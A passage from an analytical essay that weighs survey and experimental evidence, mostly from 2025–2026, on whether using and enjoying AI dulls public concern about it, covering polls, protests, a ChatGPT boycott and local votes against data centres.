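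West German television also carried advertisements, for goods that East Germans could not buy until the Wall came down. Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni compared household spending after reunification in areas that had and had not received the broadcasts, and reported in 2016 that total consumption was about the same. Households that had been able to watch spent more on the kinds of goods that companies had advertised heavily, but this difference had vanished by 1998. The advertising had influenced what people wanted, as Galbraith argued, but had not made them want more overall. That is nearer to Hayek's view that companies influence wants without determining them. It also gives little support to the idea that advertising traps people in a cycle of buying that leaves no time for politics.

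### Warnings about AI

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from harm that AI is already doing. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to see news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

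Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence that worrying about one danger of AI does not make people worry less about others. It counts against O'Sullivan's suspicion that talk of superintelligence crowds out complaints about AI companies' present power, at least as far as the public's concern goes. It does not settle whether such talk crowds out other subjects in politics, because a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for biased hiring software. The experiments also measured what people thought soon after reading headlines, which are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

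Longer warnings can change people's estimates of the danger, though the evidence is weaker. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the research institute MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

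The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this makes the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 or 60–80 percent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

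The event had most effect on people who were new to the subject.

| How much people said they already knew | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

If newcomers respond most, as the table suggests, many people who worry little about AI may not have heard the argument, which would be a less pessimistic explanation than dulled concern. But only 15 people said they had known a little, and Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when the talk might have changed how much people thought they had known. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show that experts react differently.

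The study had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers just because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they had listened to a speaker who plainly wanted a high number. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it. Both authors took part in the event. A better test would have included twice as many people, with half of them picked at random to answer the second survey before the talk.

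The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their median estimate of the danger was 50 percent. AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded. People who spend an evening at a talk about human extinction are less likely than most to be passive about it. The event shows that argument can change the views of some interested people for at least an hour, but it did not test whether argument would sway people with less interest in the subject.

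Kestin and Soares did not ask people whether they would do anything about the danger or thought they could, so even a large rise in people's estimates of the danger would not disprove O'Sullivan's theory that alarm makes people feel helpless. In Beijing, new information changed students' opinions of the government without making them more inclined to protest, so campaigners can't assume that people who become more worried about AI will become more active.

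### From television to AI products

Entertainment from television or a chatbot could make people more tolerant of their circumstances. The effect of AI in rich countries today would probably be smaller than that of television in East Germany. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, so a few extra channels greatly improved an evening. People who already have video streaming, games and social media gain less from another source of entertainment, though lonely people who use a chatbot for company may be an exception.

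In Gentzkow's explanation, the effect of a new product depends on what it replaces. If people talk to a chatbot instead of reading the news, they may learn less about politics and vote less. If they talk to it instead of watching a game show, they lose little, and may learn something if they ask about politics. The experiment in Beijing gives some reason to doubt that they will ask, since students who could suddenly look up almost anything mostly didn't look up political news. But it is easier to get an answer to a political question from a chatbot than from a foreign newspaper, and people often use chatbots for work or study, when they may come across information they weren't looking for.

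The comparison with television is also less reliable because people who use AI get comfort from the same technology that might harm them. West German television made life under the East German government more bearable, but viewers had no reason to regard television itself as the danger. Using AI could calm people, because it is familiar and helpful, or alarm them, because they see it doing more of their job every few months. We cannot tell from the television experiments which effect is stronger.

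An AI company can also influence its customers more directly than Berlusconi could, because a chatbot can respond to each person's objections, while Mediaset could only broadcast the same news to everyone. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which conversations with AI models shifted opinions on political issues. The experiments show that a company could use its product to change people's political opinions, but not that ordinary use does so, because the researchers had instructed the models to persuade.

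None of these experiments changed whether people used AI and then measured how much they worried about it, which would be the most direct test of whether using AI dulls concern. Such an experiment is practical. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks, but they studied loneliness, social life and dependence on the chatbot, and every participant used one. Researchers could instead give half of a large group a paid AI subscription and the other half a gift of equal value. Several months later, they could ask both groups about their worries about AI and invite them to sign a petition or write to an official.

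The experiment would need many participants. If 66 percent of people in the group without the subscription wanted more regulation of AI, and regular use reduced that to 61 percent, researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the subscription led only half of the people who received it to use AI more, the average effect would halve, and each group would have to be about four times as large. Free chatbots would shrink the average effect further, because many people in the comparison group would be using AI anyway.

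Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid regular users of Facebook to stay off it for four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. Those who stopped were slightly happier and less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. A similar experiment with chatbots would therefore have to measure what people learn from them as well as how much they worry about AI.

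## Opinion surveys on worry about AI and its political priority

Polls from the autumn of 2026 indicate that most Americans worry about AI but very few vote on it. Such widespread worry makes it hard to argue that comfort keeps the public from worrying at all. The small number who vote on AI could mean that the public is passive about it, or only that voters had more urgent reasons for choosing a candidate.

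### What Americans said in autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Labow reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

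Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in the same week. Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 38 percent were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

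Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats. In an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties differ less on what to do about it. In October, Navigator Research found that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI.

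Quinnipiac found that 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 percent did not have much. These answers suggest that AI users, at least, can like a product without trusting its maker, whereas Marcuse thought that people become attached to the system that supplies their comforts. People were also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), so talk of machines escaping control has not stopped them from worrying about the people who own and use the machines.

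These polls followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents and calls from company leaders for a slowdown, so some of the worry may fade. But when Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53 percent expected more harm, about the same share as in March, before that news.

### Whether worry is growing

The Pew Research Center has the longest consistent series. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results since 2021. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults.

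| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the 2021 question differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do. That change can't explain the 14-point jump between December 2022 and the following summer, because Pew used the same wording in both surveys. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December survey, and the jump came as people got to know it.

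Concern then stayed almost level for three years while far more people began using AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. If using AI made people much less concerned, so many new users should have lowered the national figure. Something else, such as news of layoffs, could have raised it by the same amount, but that would be quite a coincidence.

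Other survey measures have changed more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The fall by 2025 is consistent with people worrying less as a technology becomes familiar, but the rise a year later is not. Expectations about jobs have worsened in several polls. Gallup found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025, and a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent in under a year.

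Most of the evidence suggests that worry about AI is steady or rising, but one set of polls shows a decline. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to around four in ten. Fox News, by contrast, found in December 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Different questions could explain the different levels of worry, but the opposite trends are harder to explain.

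### Whether the heaviest users worry less

The heaviest users of AI worry about it least in general, as we would expect if using AI dulled concern. Navigator found that 26 percent of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58 percent of people who used it rarely or never. But 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, only four points below the figure for all Americans, and 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology also wanted more regulation.

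The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, shows where users are less worried about AI. It groups people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it between once and a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day.

| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
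| AI will be bad for the US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic than other people about the country and education, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. If using AI made people generally complacent, it would presumably have eased those worries too. It seems more likely that heavy users find AI useful but still expect it to harm them in some ways. Nearly two-thirds of them say the government has done too little, though they are somewhat less likely to say so than other people, as they were in Annenberg's previous survey.

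Even the gap in general feelings could exist entirely because calmer people are quicker to take up AI. In a hypothetical town, 50 people are worried about AI and 50 are relaxed. If 20 of the worried and 35 of the relaxed start using it, and nobody's opinion changes, then 36 percent of users are worried (20 of 55), compared with 67 percent of non-users (30 of 45). That gap is almost as wide as the one Navigator found.

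Annenberg's two surveys may show some of this sorting. Between February–March and June–July, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. Non-users became more negative about AI's effect on the country, heavy users became less negative, and overall opinion hardly moved. That could happen if people who had soured on AI stopped using it and so joined the non-users. The shifts are small enough to be due to chance, though. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so researchers could check whether people who started using AI became less worried afterward or were less worried to begin with.

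Other differences between AI users and non-users could also produce the gap between them. Navigator found that men were evenly split between hope and anxiety, while women were more anxious than hopeful, by 45 to 21 percent. People confident about their own finances or the economy were more hopeful than anxious, and people uneasy about either were more anxious than hopeful. If men or financially secure people also use AI more, some of the gap is due to gender or financial security rather than AI use.

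Younger adults are more likely than older ones to use AI and to expect harm from it, which is evidence against the idea that using AI products dulls concern. In the Annenberg survey, 15 percent of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34 percent of those 65 and over, but 47 percent of the younger group expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30 percent of the older group. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Younger adults have more of their careers ahead of them, which could outweigh any comfort they get from the products.

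Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's point that people may comply without approving also applies to the adoption of AI. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

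### What predicts support for regulation

The German study *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) directly tested whether people who find AI convenient are less keen to regulate it. It used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023, before the European Union had finished its AI law. About 90 percent said there should be legal requirements for AI.

The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the second depends on the first. Each answer has a table of probabilities for every combination of the answers that point to it, and multiplying them gives the probability of a person's whole set of answers:

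P(all answers) = product of P(each answer | answers pointing to it)

An algorithm searched for the arrows that best fitted the data. It repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey, and the researchers kept the arrows that turned up reliably. They ruled out some directions in advance, such as an arrow from an opinion about AI to a person's age.

In the finished network, people who think AI will make life easier are less afraid of it. Of those who strongly agreed that it would, 47 percent feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 84 percent of those who strongly disagreed. But the belief that AI makes life easier had almost no influence on whether people wanted legal requirements. Among American users, too, convenience went along with less worry but hardly reduced the demand for rules.

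The strongest predictor of support for legal requirements was what people thought of the EU's planned law. Among those who thought it not strict enough, 93 percent wanted legal requirements, compared with 73 percent of those who thought it too strict. Voting intention was the next strongest predictor, with support at 94 percent on the left and 88 percent on the right. Support was also higher among people who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media (92 percent) than among those who had not (82 percent).

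Cremaschi and colleagues measure the importance of each predictor with

share explained = variance of the groups' average answers ÷ variance of all answers

and report a share of 32.9 percent for opinion of the EU law. Their own percentages imply much less. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the averages in the four groups (too strict, not strict enough, appropriate and don't know) have a variance of about 0.004, weighted by size. The variance of all answers is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the share is under 5 percent. The published figure seems to be a share of the differences that the network can predict. With nine in ten people on the same side, there is not much left to predict.

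The arrows also can't show what causes what. Someone may dislike the EU law because they oppose regulation in general. Still, the study is evidence against one view of the passive public, that people who pay no attention to AI aren't worried about it. Among the Germans surveyed, 66 percent of those with no interest in information about AI saw it mainly as a risk, compared with 25 percent of those who were very interested.

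### How AI ranks against other issues

Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm Cygnal, asked voters after the November 2026 midterm elections what had driven their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1 percent. Mills does not report the sample or the exact question, so the figure is rough.

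Voters in larger polls also put other issues first. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran as the top priorities in Gallup's October survey.

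More people name AI as a priority when they can choose several issues. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 35 percent included AI among the issues most important to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). When Navigator asked for the top five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21 percent included AI.

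| Poll in 2026 | What people chose | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Navigator, October | Top five priorities for president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% | Not reported |

The Navigator figure had been 7 percent in December 2025, 11 percent in August and 16 percent in September. No other issue in its polls grew as much during the year, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes. This may be the alarmed stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which case public attention will fall again. Even if it does, attention to AI tripled within a year, so comfort did not keep the public from noticing it.

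### How 73 percent and 1 percent can both be true

A voter can be concerned about many issues but can have only one top issue. If every voter ranked AI third, none would name it as their top issue, even if all of them were worried about it.

Even subjects that clearly matter to people often get a low share of answers. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in May to name the country's most important problem in their own words, 1 percent said unemployment or jobs and 1 percent said taxes. The top economic answer, the cost of living, got only 15 percent, up from 8 percent in February. By Wlezien's formula, a rise like that can lower AI's ranking even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

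Some worry about AI probably shows up in surveys as concern about other issues. A man who fears that AI will take his job may tell a pollster that the economy drove his vote. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the AP-NORC poll, said that losing jobs like his own was his main worry about AI.

Even voters who care a great deal about AI will choose between two candidates on other issues if they see no difference between them on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI policy.

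Cygnal's own results support this reading. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters also sided against data centre development in 40 of the 41 local contests where it was on the ballot. They wanted action on AI even though they had not chosen their candidates on that basis.

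Low salience can still do harm. Legislators who ignore a worried public lose few seats if the worry doesn't decide votes, and Culpepper's theory predicts that organised business will then usually win. Congressional staff may already have concluded that worry about AI won't decide votes. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those staff, 93 percent chose inflation and 6 percent chose AI and data centres. They were roughly right about what would decide votes, but they answered before AI had risen so high among the public's priorities.

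Some worried people may also think nothing they do will matter. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". That is the attitude O'Sullivan calls learned helplessness, although one interview can't show how common it is.

### Richer and poorer countries

People in rich consumer societies mostly worry more about AI than people elsewhere, which is the opposite of what would happen if consumer comfort dulled concern. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, about half of people in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 percent across all 25 countries. A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published the same year, found that 39 percent of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI, compared with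 57 percent in emerging ones.

Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. In Brazil, which is much poorer than the United States, about half of adults were also more concerned than excited. South Korea is rich and has plenty of shops, entertainment and electronics, yet only 16 percent of its people were mainly concerned, the lowest share among the 25 countries. South Korea could be used to argue that consumer culture dulls concern, but anyone making that argument would also have to explain why concern is near its highest in the United States, which has an enormous advertising industry.

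People in poorer countries may be more hopeful about AI because they have more to gain from it, such as medical advice where doctors are scarce. They have also heard less about AI on average, and some may not yet have an opinion on its dangers. In poor countries, online surveys like the one from Melbourne tend to reach more educated and urban people, who may be keener on technology than the rest of the population. People can also be willing to trust an AI system and still worry about it.

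Demand for safety seems to vary less across countries than these feelings do. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, safety came out ahead of innovation in all seven countries, though not clearly in China.

In the United States, Navigator found that 29 percent of people who felt confident about their finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 49 percent of those who felt uneasy. This is the best support in these surveys for the idea that comfort dulls concern about AI. But Republicans are less anxious about AI, and with a Republican president they are also likely to be more confident about the economy, so party loyalty could account for much of the difference.

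### How far to trust the answers

People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. In an American experiment from the 1970s, about 60 percent of people agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 57 percent of a similar group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Navigator found a similar pattern for AI. A majority was concerned about every danger it listed, from cyberattacks to energy costs, but no danger got more than 44 percent when people had to pick their top two. Quinnipiac's finding that 91 percent of people think the country needs "guardrails" for AI should carry little weight, since almost nobody opposes an unspecified safeguard. The German question on legal requirements was just as vague, which may be why 73 percent of people who thought the EU law too strict still said yes.

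Some respondents may have had no opinion until a pollster asked for one. In the German survey, only 23 percent of people had heard of the EU's planned AI law, but 92 percent said whether it was too strict, too lax or appropriate. Most of them must have formed their opinion during the telephone call.

General attitudes to AI are more stable. Annenberg compared the answers the same people gave about four months apart, using a correlation that would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the same position and about 0 if they answered at random. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, nearly as high as the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI. So most people have a fairly stable view of whether AI is good or bad, but polls about particular laws are less reliable.

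Poll results also depend on wording and sponsorship. The share saying that AI is moving too fast was 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. It was about half in another September poll, of 1,502 registered voters, described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). That poll was done for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Its headline finding was that voters want the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, a contrast that makes one answer much more attractive than the other. But voters in the same poll ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. That result is more believable because a campaign for AI regulation had no reason to want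 it.

A better test of commitment is whether people still want a safeguard when they have to give something up for it. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards includes a drawback, slower development, but many Americans already want AI to slow down, so they may see that as a second benefit. A harder question would be whether they would accept the same standards if their chatbot became more expensive or a useful new medicine arrived two years later.

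## AI use, protest and local votes as signs of passivity or action

People's responses to AI are easier to count than to explain. More people use AI every year, including many who worry about it. Protests against the dangers of advanced AI have mostly been small. But on November 3, 2026, voters in dozens of American communities voted against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on.

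### How many people use AI

OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that by December the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, and over 100 million paying subscribers. That is about one paying subscriber for every twelve weekly users. The subscriber total includes business plans, so it isn't a count of people who chose to spend their own money.

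American surveys of AI use give different figures because they define use differently. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May survey by Elon University in which 65 percent had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. In Annenberg's survey, about 79 percent reported any use of AI in the past month.

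Many people use AI even though they expect it to cause harm. In the Elon survey, 69 percent of adults said AI would weaken bonds between people. When respondents chose between two statements, 64 percent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, and 36 percent agreed that it would help people find more purpose.

### Why worried people keep using it

A woman who fears AI can sensibly use ChatGPT every morning and still support rules that bind everyone, just as a driver who keeps up with fast traffic may want a lower speed limit. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, because if she quit, she would lose the help she gets and OpenAI would still have more than a billion other users.

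The surveys give this explanation some support. Most users in the Elon survey were positive about their own use, saying for instance that AI had helped them learn new things. Heavy users' support for regulation in the Navigator and Annenberg polls also fits this explanation, since people who had stopped caring about the risks would presumably not favor rules.

People sometimes use AI without really choosing to. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that 60 percent of adults read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. More adults read these summaries than use chatbots, and the summaries appear by default, without anyone signing up. Some people also have to use AI for work, but job requirements don't explain all AI use, because 49 percent of adults without a job use a language model every week.

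Habit explains some of the rest. In the Elon survey, 51 percent of users at least sometimes felt they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39 percent said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers. People who keep doing something they think is bad for them fit Winner's theory of sleepwalking better than the theory of a sensible bargain. However, a person can be lazy about writing emails and still vote. To find out whether the habit is linked to political action, researchers would have to compare how often users and similar non-users sign petitions, protest or write to officials.

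### Protests, petitions, donations and boycotts

The largest petition against advanced AI is probably the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, compared with about 33,000 for the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. However, ChatGPT has about 12,000 weekly users for each signature on the statement.

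Far fewer people have protested in the street. About 60 people joined a demonstration by the group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two others did the same outside DeepMind's. In February 2026 a couple of hundred people marched past the London offices of several AI companies. *MIT Technology Review* called it one of the biggest anti-AI protests yet. Some marched against low-quality AI content or job losses rather than superintelligence. The 1982 march for nuclear disarmament in New York was thousands of times larger.

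No public register totals donations to campaigns on AI risk, but one appeal suggests their scale. In December 2025 Soares's institute, MIRI, opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. If ChatGPT's 100 million subscribers paid an average of $10 a month, they would spend $6 million on the chatbot in under five hours. This comparison overstates people's indifference, because subscribers get something for their money immediately, while donors may never learn whether their gifts made any difference.

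A boycott of ChatGPT attracted more people. The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026, partly over a political donation by OpenAI's president, and grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US military for classified work. Organisers soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but their count included people who had shared the message online without cancelling. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. ChatGPT nonetheless gained about 300 million weekly users between February and December.

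The QuitGPT boycott shows that many people will act against an AI company when acting is easy. Users could switch to a similar product in a few taps. But those who moved to Claude were still using advanced AI, and their complaint was about politics and the military, so the boycott is poor evidence of resistance to the technology itself.

### What voters decided about data centres

Opposition to data centres began well before the midterm elections. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites a Data Center Watch estimate that local resistance blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In January 2026, 28 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre within three miles of their home. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that half opposed it by October.

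Opponents often had to organise before anyone could vote. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and handed in 1,529 by March 20. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, campaigners in Frederick County, Maryland, home to roughly 300,000 people, submitted 24,053 signatures against a rezoning. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which drew signatories from around the world, had only a few times as many signatures by the end of 2025.

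On November 3, the side favouring limits on data centres won 40 of the 41 local contests that Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted in ten states. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| What the measure did or would have done | Contests | States |
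|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | |
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Require zoning, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Express opposition without legal force | 2 | Illinois |
| **Defeated** | | |
| Express support without legal force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
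| Allow or advance development at a particular site | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The wording did not mention data centres, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood wanted one.

Redbud Consulting's online tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), covers 47 measures, six more than Ballotpedia's list. Alex Lundry, who built the tracker, reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of the 47. Both lists have 21 measures in Ohio, so the six extra ones were in other states. At least three were in Maine, where Lundry counts seven pauses and Ballotpedia lists three pauses and a partial ban. Maine's state government does not report results on local questions, so Redbud collected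 them town by town.

*The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), an article from the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, calls all 47 measures moratoriums. It gives the number that passed as 46 in one place and 44 in another. Neither can be right, because in 13 contests a yes vote meant allowing or endorsing a data centre, and opponents won by defeating the measure. The article also puts support for restrictions at 77 percent of all votes, but Lundry's total is 73 percent. The 77 percent figure is the median result across the contests, which counts a village as much as a city.

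These margins aren't representative of the country. Only about 260,000 people voted in the 47 contests, often in places where opponents had already organised, and data centre regulation was not on most ballots, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out. But national polls also show widespread opposition. In the CBS exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed building a data centre in their community, including 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans.

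CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most opponents voted Democratic, but Republicans who opposed a local data centre mostly still voted for Republican candidates. They could reject the data centre on a ballot measure without abandoning their party. This helps to explain why AI was hardly a reason for choosing a candidate, even though voters rejected it in nearly every direct vote.

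People may also exaggerate how much an issue influenced their vote. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, the pollster TrueDot.ai asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Votes on a measure avoid this problem because nobody has to remember or estimate what influenced them.

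### What motivated the opposition

Lundry thinks voters were angry about the cost of living, and that a data centre was the one part of it they could vote down. Higher electricity bills were the top worry about data centres in the TrueDot survey (23 percent), followed by harm from AI and strain on the electricity grid (15 percent each) and water use (13 percent). In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also names electricity prices as the main concern. OpenAI might prefer the public to be upset about bills, which a company can offer to pay, but other surveys also find that most opponents have local or environmental reasons.

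Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 percent opposed a local data center in March, compared with 53 percent who would oppose a local nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked people in April to explain their position in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Most of the remaining objections were about AI itself.

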